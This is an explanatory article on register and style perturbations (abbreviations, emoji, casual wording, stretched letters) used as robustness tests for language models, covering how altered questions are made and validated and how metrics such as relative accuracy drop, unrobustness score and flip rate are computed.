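# Register and style perturbations as robustness tests for language models

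## What are register and style perturbations?

Register and style perturbations deliberately change how a test question is written without changing its subject or correct answer. Researchers use them to test whether a language model, a program that answers questions by predicting text, gives the same answer to a casual or abbreviated question as to the standard version, called the canonical question. More generally, a perturbation is any deliberate change to the wording or spelling of a test question. It is meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and a reader can still find it.

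*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, or fixed set of test questions. In one question, models must complete the sentence "The capital of Japan is" with Tokyo, Kyoto, Osaka or Hiroshima. One altered version replaces the country's name with the Japanese flag. The other four wordings below illustrate the same kind of change but do not come from the benchmark.

| Perturbation | What changes | Altered question | What a robust model should do |
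|---|---|---|---|
| Abbreviation | A shortened form, standard or informal, replaces a word or phrase | The cap. of Japan is | Take "cap." as "capital" |
| Word reordering | The same words stand in another order that readers still understand | Of Japan the capital is | Keep the relation between capital and country |
| Emoji substitution | An emoji replaces the word it stands for | The capital of 🇯🇵 is | Take the flag as "Japan" |
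| Colloquial form | The question takes a casual, conversational wording | Japan's capital, yeah, that's gotta be | Pass over the chatty frame |
| Letter repetition | A word grows longer for emphasis, as in "sooo" | The capitallll of Japan is | Take the stretched word as "capital" |

A robust model should pick Tokyo for all five wordings, but its replies can differ in other ways. For example, a chat system could reasonably answer the casual version in a casual tone.

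### Register, style and social meaning

Register is the way of writing that suits a situation, such as a formal letter, a text message or a search query. Biber's multidimensional analysis, which dates from 1988, measures it by counting many linguistic features across a body of texts and looking for groups of features that rise and fall together. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, applied the method to human and machine-written texts in English and Czech, and *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compares five registers, including academic writing, on 67 features. Registers in this sense differ in many features at once. A message to a friend, for example, has a different greeting, verbs, punctuation and spelling from a letter to a bank. A perturbation usually changes only one feature, so a model that can handle the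 abbreviation "cap." could still have trouble with a real text message.

Style is a looser term than register, and here it covers a writer's choices among ways of saying the same thing, whether or not the situation calls for them. The looser term is needed because not all five changes mark a register. Stretched letters and chatty phrasing are informal, but abbreviations appear in both text messages and technical manuals. Altıntaş and colleagues connect their word reordering with old orthographic conventions, which have little to do with informality. Their "Register & Style" category also includes search-query shorthand and character substitution, and is more a practical grouping than a linguistic one.

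These perturbations are linked by an idea from sociolinguistics, that two expressions can have the same referential meaning but differ in social meaning, which is what a reader infers about the writer and the occasion. In *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, Nguyen and Rosseel (2025) give the example of "c u tonite" and "see you tonight". Both mean that the writer will see the reader that evening, but the short version may seem more informal and its writer younger. Linguists call such pairs variants, a notion that Nguyen and Rosseel trace to William Labov's work in 1972.

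Language models pick up some of this social meaning. Nguyen and Rosseel showed people and models pairs of tweets that differed in one word, such as "nvr" and "never", and collected ratings of formality and of the writer's carefulness and age. People's and models' ratings generally correlated strongly, but their distributions differed, as did the results for particular kinds of spelling. A robust model can still recognize the difference between "nvr" and "never". The tests require only that this difference not change a factual answer. Whether social meaning should ever change an answer is a separate and harder question.

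### Neighbouring kinds of change

Noise is accidental corruption, such as typing slips, missing spaces and scanning errors. "Teh" is noise, but "funnnn" is not, because the writer added the extra letters on purpose. Computational work has often ignored this difference. Nguyen and Rosseel point out that the field has tended to treat spelling variation as a problem to solve, for instance by converting it to standard spelling before any other processing.

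A dialect is the form of a language used in a region or community, and its speakers change register with the occasion, for example between a sermon and a joke. Altıntaş and colleagues place dialects under a separate heading, "Linguistic Variety", together with historical spellings and the mixing of languages. They also put spelling and grammatical mistakes in their own categories. Translation replaces the whole language. In the benchmark, native speakers translated 40 English questions into Farsi, Italian, Turkish and Mandarin Chinese, and each translation became a new canonical question with its own altered versions.

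Negation differs from all of these because it changes what the question asks. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, turn "What planet is known as the 'red' planet?" into a question about what planet is *not* known by that name. A model that answered "Mars" to both would be consistent but wrong on the second. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, distinguish invariance tests, where the output should stay the same after the change, from directional expectation tests, where it should change in a known way. Register and style tests are invariance tests. The paper's example of a directional expectation test replaces "England" with "Turkey" in one of two questions about the population of England, after which a system should no longer call the questions duplicates.

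These categories overlap in practice. Moradi and Samwald repeat a random letter in a word, so that "hearts" becomes "heartts", and count the result as a simulated typing error. Altıntaş and colleagues count repetition for emphasis as style. Four n's in a row look deliberate and a doubled t looks like a typo, but "soo" could be either, and the model has only the spelling to tell them apart.

Abbreviations can lose information. "Cap." might stand for "capital" or "captain", and "min" for "minute" or "minimum". The four city names in the Japan question make the meaning clear, but an open question with no options might not give enough context. Changing the word order can also change the meaning. Ribeiro and colleagues pair "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" with "Is Ethan hurting Sean?", which uses the same words to ask a different question, whereas "Is Nicole related to Heather?" means the same thing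 when the names are swapped. Emoji can cause a similar problem when they are added to a text instead of replacing part of it. For example, a smiling face at the end of a film review is new evidence about the reviewer's opinion.

Classification can be inconsistent even within one benchmark. Altıntaş and colleagues discuss the casual phrasing "Turkey's capital turns out to be" under linguistic variety, though colloquial language belongs to their register category. Italian phonetic spellings appear twice with identical scores, once under orthographic errors and once under register and style variations. A category's average therefore depends partly on where the compilers put ambiguous cases, so results for a single perturbation are easier to interpret.

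### Tokens and tokenizers

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, characters or bytes. Each token has a number in the tokenizer's vocabulary, and the model uses that number to look up a vector, the list of values it computes with. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of "dogs". One tokenizer may cut it into "dog" and "s", so that the model can reuse what it has learned about "dog" but has to combine it with a plural ending. Another may keep "dogs" whole, so that a single token represents both the animal and the plural.

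Most tokenizers are learned from a large body of text, and a string's frequency in that text largely determines whether it gets its own token or is split into pieces. The typo "teh" may become a single token if it appears often enough, but it probably will not if the text is carefully edited. Unusual spellings therefore tend to produce unusual tokens. For example, most of the tokenizers in the benchmark split the historical spelling "Japane" into "Jap" and "ane", neither of which is the name of a country. Abbreviations, emoji and repeated letters can have a similar effect. Word reordering mostly leaves the words whole and changes their order, so word splitting alone cannot explain every wrong answer.

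### How a model picks one of four options

In a multiple-choice completion test, the evaluation software usually scores each option by the probability the model assigns to it, rather than having the model write an answer. The software appends each option in turn to a prompt such as "The capital of Japan is", and the model assigns each token of the option a probability given all the text before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole option. In practice, the software adds their logarithms instead, which gives the same ranking.

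Raw probability puts long options at a disadvantage, since each further token multiplies the total by a number that is at most one. Altıntaş and colleagues use a score that allows for length, the byte-length normalized log-likelihood:

score(option) = log P(option | question) ÷ length of the option in bytes

The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Suppose the logarithms for the canonical question are −1.0 for Tokyo, −3.0 for Kyoto, −3.5 for Osaka and −4.5 for Hiroshima. An ordinary Latin letter takes one byte, so the first three names are five bytes long and Hiroshima is nine. Dividing each logarithm by the name's length gives scores of −0.20, −0.60, −0.70 and −0.50, so the model's answer is Tokyo.

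If the flag replaces "Japan" and only the figure for Tokyo changes, a drop to −2.0 makes Tokyo's score −0.40. The model is less sure, but the test still records a correct answer. A drop to −3.0 makes the score −0.60, so Hiroshima wins at −0.50, although it is still much less probable than Tokyo before the correction for length. Counting right and wrong answers therefore misses some loss of confidence, and the scoring rule can affect when an answer flips.

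The procedure suits base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. It cannot record other responses, such as a question about what "cap." means or a reply that the question is unclear, and random guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. Altıntaş and colleagues chose easy questions, each of which more than 70 percent of their models answered correctly in canonical form. A wrong answer to the altered version is therefore more likely to result from the wording than from ignorance of geography.

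### A short history

Tests of style grew out of tests of noise, which add errors to the input text. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) corrupted the input to systems that translated French, German and Czech into English. They used real errors from Wikipedia edits and language learners' writing, and artificial ones made by swapping or scrambling letters. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale up to 100. One French system scored 42.54 on clean text, 17.42 with real errors, and 10.52 with two letters swapped in every word of at least four letters.

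That changes the text far more than adding one emoji to a sentence. Still, a native German speaker had no trouble with a scrambled passage that the machines could not handle, and spell-checking recovered only part of the lost performance. The Czech collection of learners' errors also included colloquial forms, so casual words and misspellings could be grouped together at this stage.

In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues applied ideas from software testing to the problem with CheckList, a method and tool for writing many small tests of particular abilities. Its invariance tests compare a system's outputs before and after a change to the input, so they need no correct answer. When the researchers swapped neighbouring characters in tweets, five sentiment classifiers failed 3.8 to 10.4 percent of the tests. Another test, which comes close to a change of register, rephrases "Can I gain weight from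 not eating enough?" as "Do you think I can gain weight from not eating enough?" A system passes if it recognises the two as duplicates. The language model BERT failed 69 percent of such tests, and its successor RoBERTa failed 25 percent.

In 2021 Moradi and Samwald assembled fourteen automatic perturbations, seven to characters and seven to words, and used them to test four models on five tasks. BERT's score for sorting questions by type fell from 90.4 to 78.8 when a letter was repeated and to 74.5 when words were randomly shuffled. Shuffling yields sentences like "What is the common most color eye?", so the second drop is weak evidence of how BERT handles word orders that people actually use. Moradi and Samwald warned that changes to words may alter the meaning and need checking.

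*NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2021) appeared the same year with a much wider catalogue. It collected 117 transformations that researchers contributed as code, including abbreviations, "Emojify", "Slangificator" and a "Yoda Transformation". It dropped strict logical equivalence as the standard and included sociolinguistic variation and style alongside human mistakes. This made register a subject for robustness testing in its own right, but it also means that some of the transformations may change the meaning of a text. The models in these early studies are all old now, so their scores matter less than the methods.

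Work from 2025 and 2026 has turned towards everyday variation that people select with some care. Nguyen and Rosseel built a small, tightly controlled set of tweets. Altıntaş and colleagues had native speakers curate the altered questions in their benchmark of about 5,000 examples, which they contrast with earlier adversarial and synthetic tests. But language models now write some of the test material. For one check, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview to write 800 versions of 100 medical facts in textbook, patient, clinical-note and colloquial registers. It examines probes (small classifiers that work on a model's internal values) rather than the model's answers. *Lost in the Request* (2026) extends the study of varied wording to agents that retrieve and act on email.

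## How are the altered questions made, and how is their meaning checked?

Researchers have native speakers, rule-based programs or language models alter the questions. Whichever method they use, they need to check that the correct answer has stayed the same. Otherwise, a model that correctly changes its answer when the meaning changes will look unreliable. Some studies assume without checking that the correct answer is unchanged. Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026), in *When is Routing Meaningful?*, study programs that pass each query to one of several language models. They assume that rewording a query does not change which model would answer it best, so they count every changed choice as a fault, even after a full rewrite.

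### Writing by native speakers

A native speaker reads the canonical question, picks a word or phrase to change, writes the new version as people might type it, and checks that the answer is still correct. Altıntaş and colleagues relied on native speakers to curate their benchmark. Native speakers know things that are hard to put into a program, such as which abbreviations are common and which words a writer would stretch for emphasis. They can also look at the answer options before choosing an emoji.

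The main drawback of editing by hand is the time and money it takes. Dhole and colleagues say that an earlier project, in which people edited every test example by hand, may have produced better results but would be costly to repeat for each new task. Checking is slow too. Moradi and Samwald needed about a minute per item to decide whether an altered text still made sense and matched its label. At that speed, one person would need more than 80 hours to check 5,000 questions, not counting the time to write them.

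Handwritten questions also reflect their writers' habits. Slang varies by age and place, and two people will rarely write the same casual version of a question. Writers who check their own work can easily miss a second meaning because they already know the intended one.

### Fixed rules

A rule makes the same kind of edit to any text, so one program can quickly alter thousands of questions. Most of Moradi and Samwald's character rules begin by picking a word at random. The program then inserts a letter, deletes one, swaps two neighbours, or replaces a letter with one beside it on the keyboard. To repeat a letter, it picks one other than the word's first or last and adds one copy. This rule can make "heartts" but not "sooo", because "so" has no inner letters. Since it picks words at random, it produces typing slips rather than emphasis.

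The word rules are just as mechanical. One shuffles a run of neighbouring words. Another changes a verb such as "measures" to "does not measure". The synonym rule uses WordNet, a database of English word meanings. In a question about golf balls, it replaced "diameter" with "diam" and "golf" with "golf_game", and the model RoBERTa then classified the question, which asked for a distance, as a request for a definition. Because the rule had accidentally produced an abbreviation as well as a phrase that no one would write, it is unclear which of the two caused the error.

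Moradi and Samwald asked 20 people to compare altered texts with the originals. For the character rules and three mild word rules (repeated words, changed verb tense, and singular verbs swapped with plural ones), participants judged that 94 percent of the texts were understandable and kept their meaning. Of the texts altered by word deletion, synonyms, negation or word order, 39 percent still made sense and fitted the original label, 12 percent made sense but needed a new label, and 49 percent no longer made sense. The researchers had filtered the deletion, synonym and negation items by hand before testing models on them. They had not filtered the word-order items, and did not expect reordering to change the meaning. The models' word-order scores therefore include an unknown number of questions that people could not have answered.

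Some emoji rules replace words, while others only add emoji. Emojify, a transformation in Dhole and colleagues' NL-Augmenter catalogue, swaps words for emoji of similar meaning. Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026) instead scatter emoji from a set of 115 through the text in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, a study of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. In their example, "What is the capital of France?" keeps all its words and gains an emoji at the end. A model can ignore that emoji and still read the whole question, but after a substitution it has to work out the missing word, so a good result on one test is weak evidence about the other.

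Ayadi and colleagues also randomly duplicate characters, as in "Whatt", and insert slang, as in "What is the capital of France rofl?" The rest of that question stays in standard English, so it is not much like a colloquial question, in which the wording itself is casual. They apply each change at intensities of 4 and 16. For word changes, the intensity is a count of words, capped at the length of the prompt, so an intensity of 16 can affect every word of a short prompt.

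Dhole and colleagues had contributors submit test cases with their code, and they tagged transformations with labels such as "possible-meaning-alteration". Each tag covers a whole transformation, so users still have to find the individual sentences whose meaning has changed.

### A shared catalogue of rules

Two studies can use the same name for different edits, which makes their results hard to compare. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) tries to solve this with a catalogue of 68 standard perturbations, available as a Python library or a web service. For each call, the user supplies the text, the name of one perturbation and a seed. The seed is a number that fixes the program's random choices, so repeating a call to a rule-based perturbation always gives the same output.

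Some of the names are easy to misread. "Repeated_chars" stretches words for emphasis, turning "so" into "sooo". But "abbreviations" expands short forms, for example "e.g." into "for example", and "emoji" converts emoticons into emoji without changing any words. To change the register, the service has a language model rewrite the text in formal, casual, academic, legal or child's language, and the result can differ between calls.

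To check meaning, Tran had another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, judge 313 pairs of original and altered texts. A judge could do well by approving texts that had hardly changed, so Tran also measured edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. According to the judge, formatting changes kept the meaning every time, and word-level changes kept it 74 percent of the time. On average, perturbations intended to preserve meaning did so 67 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for those that deliberately changed the content, so the judge could at least tell the two groups apart.

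Tran acknowledges that this is still a light check, because all the pairs came from six source texts. The judge also accepted at least one doubtful rewrite, which turned "What is the capital of France" into a question beginning "Why did the capital of France". Tran prints only the opening, but a question that starts that way is unlikely to have Paris as its answer.

Tran also lists twelve cases from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, in which a model's answer flipped. The program altered only the questions, not the answer options, and the judge accepted all twelve altered questions as equivalent to the originals. When "Which is a renewable resource?" became "Which isss aaaa renewable resource?", a model's answer changed from trees to aluminum. Few people would stretch "is" and "a" for emphasis, but a reader can still find the answer.

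Tran chose these twelve cases because the model got them wrong, so they don't show how often such errors occur. In the larger study behind them, which covered 1,172 questions, stretching letters lowered accuracy by an average of 1.88 percentage points. Swapping easily confused words, such as "of" and "off", changed about fifty answers on each model but had little net effect on accuracy, because the corrected answers and new errors roughly cancelled out.

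### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can recast a whole sentence in casual English, which is beyond a simple rule. It can also change facts, numbers or emphasis along the way, so its output needs closer checking. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, set out one of the more careful procedures. They cover 17 kinds of change, of which their "style" test, a rewrite into highly casual English, comes closest to a colloquial form. For tasks in which a model picks or assigns a label, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, they worked as follows:

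1. They drew random items from existing test sets and prompted GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, to make one kind of change. For instance, a prompt that asked for a compound word led GPT-4o to turn "it would be easy" into "it would be a no-brainer".
2. They measured the edit distance between each original and its rewrite, and discarded rewrites that had changed more than expected.
3. Four paid annotators per item judged whether GPT-4o had made the right kind of change and whether the text was fluent. The researchers excluded annotators who failed control questions, and kept the items that a majority of the rest accepted.
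4. Annotators then labelled the altered items without knowing the original labels. If the meaning had changed, the researchers updated the correct answer.
5. Annotators could also choose "Neutral" or "Not sure", and the researchers rejected items that drew this response, since people could no longer solve them.

The result was about 100 altered items for each kind of change in each task, and the annotation cost 7,233 euros.

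Most tests kept 70 to 90 percent of their items at the fluency check. Casual style kept the most, at 93 percent, while derivation, which replaces a simple word with one that has a prefix or suffix, kept only 50 percent. These figures measure how well GPT-4o followed its instructions. A fluent rewrite can still have a different answer, so blind relabelling is needed to check for changes. When GPT-4o added negation to film reviews, for example, 53 percent of the labels changed.

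The checks may also make the casual items less informal than real casual writing. Annotators could accept only text that was "fluent and grammatical", and much of what people type to friends is neither by the usual standards. The edit-distance filter could remove the heaviest rewrites as well. One of the paper's examples turns "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "It's no fun seeing a kid suffer", which is casual but has no slang spelling or missing words.

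Otmakhova and colleagues used lighter checks for school mathematics problems and for instructions such as "use 2 bullet points", two tasks in which models write out an answer. They skipped the fluency check, used only the kinds of change for which they had earlier kept more than 70 percent of the altered items, and judged for themselves whether each altered item was solvable and had the same answer. This saves money, but the people who designed the test also approve its items, and a kind of change that works on film reviews may work less well on arithmetic.

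Their published decisions show that such a check has to catch rewrites that change a problem's meaning or make it unclear. One problem describes a class of 12 boys and 12 girls, in which a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on the varsity team, and asks how many students are not on the team. The answer is 17. GPT-4o's version says that a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are *not* on the team, so the researchers kept that version and changed the answer to 7. In another problem, about counting blue birds, GPT-4o replaced one "blue" with the invented word "sprat". The researchers rejected that version because no one can tell whether a sprat bird is blue.

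### When the tested model wrote the questions

GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, so it may have had an advantage on text it wrote itself. To check this, Otmakhova and colleagues compared the share of GPT-4o's rewrites that annotators had accepted for each kind of change with GPT-4o's own robustness to that change. The correlation was low and statistically insignificant. For example, GPT-4o was good at writing Singaporean English, but its answers were comparatively unstable on questions written that way. It was bad at derivation but more robust to it.

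This is good evidence against one version of the objection, that a model will handle any kind of change it can write well. But GPT-4o could still have a general advantage. If its own phrasing made every kind of change slightly easier for it, its scores would rise across the board without affecting the correlation. With at most 17 kinds of change to compare, the analysis could also miss a moderate correlation. A more direct test would be to have several models rewrite the same questions, then run every model on every set. Any advantage was probably not large, since GPT-4o switched between right and wrong answers more often than the other four large models on questions about what a pronoun refers to.

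### How each kind of change can fail

The table below uses invented examples. Each row starts from one canonical question and makes the same kind of change to it twice.

| Perturbation | Canonical question | Meaning survives | Meaning fails | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbreviation | What is the capital of California? | What is the capital of Calif.? | What is the capital of CA? | "CA" is also the country code for Canada, so Ottawa is a fair answer |
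| Word reordering | Which animal does the owl eat? | The owl does eat which animal? | Which animal does eat the owl? | The question now asks for the owl's predator |
| Emoji substitution | What mainly causes tides on Earth? | What mainly causes tides on 🌍? | What mainly causes 🌊 on Earth? | The emoji can mean waves, which wind causes, or tides, which the Moon mainly causes |
| Colloquial form | Ana has two apples and buys three more. How many does she have? | Ana's got two apples and grabs three more. How many's she got now? | Ana's got a couple of apples and grabs a few more. How many's she got now? | "A few" does not give a number |
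| Letter repetition | What would you expect to find in a desert? | What would you expect to find in a desertttt? | What would you expect to find in a dessert? | One extra "s" makes another word, and sugar becomes a better answer than sand |

Some of these failures would pass the simpler checks. The "dessert" question is fluent and differs from the original by one letter, so neither a fluency check nor an edit-distance filter would remove it. Moradi and Samwald's repetition rule could produce it by chance. Blind relabelling should catch it, because a reader who has not seen the original will probably choose sugar.

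The ambiguity in the "CA" question is harder to catch because the answer depends on whether the reader takes "CA" to mean California or Canada. A group of Americans might all answer Sacramento without noticing the second reading, and then a "Not sure" option wouldn't help. As with "cap." in the Japan question, the answer options can settle the meaning, but a list with both Sacramento and Ottawa leaves two defensible answers. Annotators therefore need to see the options as well as the question, and a judge that compares only the original and altered wordings could get either case wrong.

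## How is a change of answer measured?

Researchers ask the same model the original question and an altered version, then compare the two answers. They can measure how much the model's accuracy fell, how often it was right on only one version, or how often it changed its answer at all. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Altıntaş and colleagues use the relative accuracy drop, which is the share of canonical accuracy that the model loses:

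relative accuracy drop = (canonical accuracy − perturbed accuracy) ÷ canonical accuracy

Dividing the drop in accuracy by canonical accuracy accounts for models' different starting levels. A fall from 0.80 to 0.77 and a fall from 0.40 to 0.37 are both 3 percentage points, but the relative drops are 0.0375 and 0.075. If accuracy rises, the relative drop is negative.

Otmakhova and colleagues use an unrobustness score, U:

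U = (100 ÷ N) × the sum of |mᵢ − oᵢ| over all N pairs

Here oᵢ is 1 if the model answers the original version of question i correctly and 0 otherwise, and mᵢ is the same for the modified version. A pair adds 1 to the sum when the model answers only one version correctly, so U is the percentage of such pairs.

The answer-flip rate is the percentage of pairs with two different answers, right or wrong:

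flip rate = 100 × (number of pairs with different answers) ÷ N

In the following invented example, a model answers 100 questions before and after a casual rewrite.

| Canonical version | Altered version | Questions | Counts towards U? | Counts as a flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72 | No | No |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong | Right | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 4 | No | Yes |
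| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 11 | No | No |

The model gets 80 questions right before the rewrite and 77 after it, so the relative accuracy drop is (0.80 − 0.77) ÷ 0.80 = 0.0375. U is 8 + 5 = 13 percent, and the flip rate is 8 + 5 + 4 = 17 percent. The drop is small because the five new correct answers offset most of the eight new errors. In Tran's test of easily confused words, the same kind of offsetting hid a flip rate of roughly 4 percent.

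The flip rate can be computed without an answer key, but it only makes sense if both versions have the same correct answer. In the varsity-team problem, the correct answer changed from 17 to 7. A model that answers 17 and then 7 is right both times and adds nothing to U, yet its change of answer counts as a flip. If the model answers 17 both times, the second answer is wrong and adds 1 to U, but no flip is recorded.

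U can also handle partial credit. For a task that asks models to find names of people, places and organisations in a sentence, Otmakhova and colleagues give each answer an F1 score between 0 and 1, which accounts for both missed names and false ones, instead of marking it right or wrong. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 on one sentence adds 0.3 to the sum, so U is no longer a simple percentage of pairs.

All three measures miss changes in confidence that leave the answer the same, as in the earlier Tokyo example. Researchers with access to a model's probabilities can also report the average change in the correct option's lead over the most probable wrong option.

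### Why U counts improvements

Otmakhova and colleagues argue that a model is brittle even when rewording a question changes its answer from wrong to right, because its success still depends on how the question is worded. Penalising this change is reasonable if the test is about consistency. When two people ask for the same fact in different ways and only one gets the right answer, the model has treated them differently, whichever of them used the standard wording.

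The argument is weaker if the rewrite made the question clearer or if the model is guessing. If the new version spells out an obscure abbreviation from the canonical question, the model may have improved for a good reason. A model that guesses independently among four options on each version has an expected U of 37.5 percent and an expected flip rate of 75 percent, though its expected accuracy is the same on both. A low U is a good sign only when accuracy is high, because a model that always picks the first option has a flip rate of zero, and also a U of zero if the options stay in place.

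It is best to report new errors and new correct answers separately, though readers can also work them out from U and the two accuracies. In the example, U is 13 and accuracy fell by 3 points, so there were (13 + 3) ÷ 2 = 8 new errors and (13 − 3) ÷ 2 = 5 new correct answers per 100 questions.

### The floor set by guessing

A model that cannot make sense of the altered questions will still get about a quarter of them right by luck if each has four options. The models trained by Altıntaş and colleagues averaged 0.95 on the canonical English questions, so for a model at that level a complete loss of understanding would give a relative drop of

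(0.95 − 0.25) ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.74

and not 1. A drop of 0.37 is therefore about half of what guessing would produce. The drop can exceed 0.74 only if the model does worse than chance, for instance because the new wording points it towards a particular wrong option.

The floor matters more for weak models. If canonical accuracy is 0.50, falling to chance produces a drop of only 0.50, and a model that was already guessing can hardly drop at all. Altıntaş and colleagues left the older model mBERT out of one comparison because it was close to chance and often had negative drops. But they kept XGLM-564M, a small multilingual model, whose average drop of 0.09 was the lowest of the twenty models in that comparison. This low drop is poor evidence of robustness, because the model's average canonical accuracy, 0.50, was also the lowest, and on the Farsi questions it was exactly at chance.

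One remedy is to divide the drop in accuracy by the model's canonical accuracy above chance (canonical accuracy − 0.25). A fall from 0.95 to 0.60 is then a loss of 0.50, compared with 0.37 on the usual formula. This scale is easier to read, but it becomes unstable when canonical accuracy is close to 0.25, so very weak models still need to be left out.

### Sampling error

A test uses a small sample of the questions that people could ask, and another sample would give a somewhat different accuracy. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. For an accuracy p measured on n independent questions, it is

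standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 40 questions and 70 percent accuracy, the standard error of the accuracy is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.072, or about 7 percentage points. A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 56 to 84 percent. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

Small samples seriously limit tests of single perturbations. Altıntaş and colleagues have 1,180 English examples spread over 42 kinds of change, an average of about 28 each. Otmakhova and colleagues have about 100 items for each kind of change, so a U of 13 percent has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Several altered versions of the same question also provide less information than the same number of separate questions, because a model that doesn't know the fact will probably fail them all.

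The relative accuracy drop is a ratio of two related numbers, so its error is harder to calculate by formula. Altıntaş and colleagues estimate it with the bootstrap, which uses resampling. For the invented example, a program would draw 100 pairs at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and calculate the drop. After doing this 10,000 times, it would discard the lowest and highest 2.5 percent of the results. The remaining range, the 95 percent interval, would run from about −0.05 to 0.12. The data are compatible with a drop three times as large as the measured one or with a small improvement.

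The program has to draw the two versions of each question together. Both versions ask for the same fact, so comparing them cancels out much of the variation in difficulty. The standard error of the example's 3-point difference is 3.6 points with pairs, but it would be 5.8 points if the two accuracies came from separate sets of 100 questions.

Paired tests use the same advantage to assess whether a difference could easily be due to chance. In the example, only the 13 questions that the model got right in just one style provide information about a change in accuracy. If the casual style had no overall effect, each of these questions would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 8 to 5 would then occur 58 percent of the time, so the example is no real evidence that casual wording lowers accuracy. With 13 changes, the split would have to be at least 11 to 2 to pass the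 usual 5 percent threshold.

Altıntaş and colleagues apply a related test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, to pairs of models. It ranks the differences between two models by size and checks whether those in one model's favour outweigh the others. Fourteen models make 91 pairs, so unless researchers set a threshold stricter than 5 percent, they would expect four or five pairs to appear to differ by chance even if no two models did.

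Resampling the questions does not show how much a result varies between training runs, so Altıntaş and colleagues trained a model with the Llama-3.2 tokenizer three times, each from different random starting values. The average drops were 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27, but single categories varied more. The drop for added accent marks and similar signs in languages other than English ranged from 0.44 to 0.56. A gap of a few hundredths between two models, each trained once, may therefore not be caused by their tokenizers.

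### Repeated runs and neutral paraphrases

Many chat systems choose each word partly at random, so they can give two different answers to the same question. This alone can produce a high U. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of answering each question correctly on every attempt. If researchers run the same questions twice, the model will be right on one run and wrong on the other for an expected 18 percent of them (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), even though its expected drop in accuracy is zero. For both U and the flip rate, researchers need a baseline from repeated runs of the unchanged question, or they may mistake ordinary randomness for sensitivity to style.

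A model's answers can vary between runs because of random sampling. Researchers can reduce this problem by making the sampling less random, or by asking each version of a question many times and comparing how often the model is right. Tests that compare the probabilities of fixed options do not have this source of variation, but repeating a run is still a useful check on the software. Tran's catalogue includes a control that returns the text unchanged, which users can run alongside the real perturbations.

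A second baseline should reword the question without changing its register. For "The capital of Japan is", a neutral paraphrase might be "Japan's capital city is". Suppose the flip rate is 6 percent for repeated runs, 14 percent for neutral paraphrases and 17 percent for casual rewrites. Most of the 17 percent would then be a reaction to new wording of any kind, and casualness could explain at most a small part. Without the neutral paraphrases, a researcher might attribute the whole 17 percent to casualness.

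The paraphrase should change about as much text as the casual version does, because rewriting a whole sentence will probably cause more flips than changing one word. Otmakhova and colleagues' test set allows a rough comparison because it includes changes from active to passive voice, which rearrange a sentence without making it casual. A model's U on those items can be compared with its U on casual style.

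### Choosing questions that models already answer well

Altıntaş and colleagues chose questions that most of their own models answer correctly, which also affects the scores. A model that answers 38 of 40 canonical questions correctly can lose up to 38 correct answers but gain only two. So the test can detect harm from a perturbation much better than benefit, and U will be close to the fall in accuracy.

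Selection can also create a drop in accuracy when the new wording does no harm. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model has an 80 percent chance of answering any version of a question correctly, regardless of how it answers the other versions. A researcher tries 1,000 questions and keeps the 800 or so that the model gets right. Canonical accuracy on this set is 100 percent by construction, but the model will answer only about 80 percent of the altered versions correctly, a relative drop of 0.20 even though the perturbation had no effect.

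The real effect in the benchmark is probably much smaller, since a question that most of fourteen models answer correctly is more likely to be easy than to have been answered correctly by luck. But the canonical wording may suit all the models, and then a neutral paraphrase written after the selection would show a drop too. There is also a bias in the other direction, because models tend to be confident about very easy facts, so a change of wording may reduce accuracy less there than on harder questions. It is hard to say which bias is larger, and the drop on these questions should not be read as an estimate for questions in general.

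### Judging open-ended answers

A program can easily mark some written answers. Otmakhova and colleagues check only the final number in a mathematics solution, and count an instruction task as correct only if the reply meets every stated requirement. Explanations and advice are harder to mark because many texts could be equally good.

A common solution is to use a second language model as a judge. The judge can compare each answer with a reference answer, which gives the right-or-wrong marks needed for U, or it can decide whether the two answers agree, which gives a flip rate. Either way, the judge's biases can affect the result. A judge biased toward formal prose would mark down a casual reply even if the facts were the same.

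Another option is to score the quality of each answer with a reward model, which is trained on people's preferences between answers. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?*, use one to score long answers to open questions, because they argue that a one-word or one-letter answer shows too little of what a model has understood. They report that robustness tends to decline as developers fine-tune a model, first on example answers and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains it towards answers that people prefer.

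In Wang and colleagues' 2023 preprint, a program misspells words, swaps their positions or replaces them with supposed synonyms, altering 10, 20 or 33 percent of the sentence. A reward model scores the original question with its answer, then the altered question with the new answer. The drop rate is the share of the original score lost.

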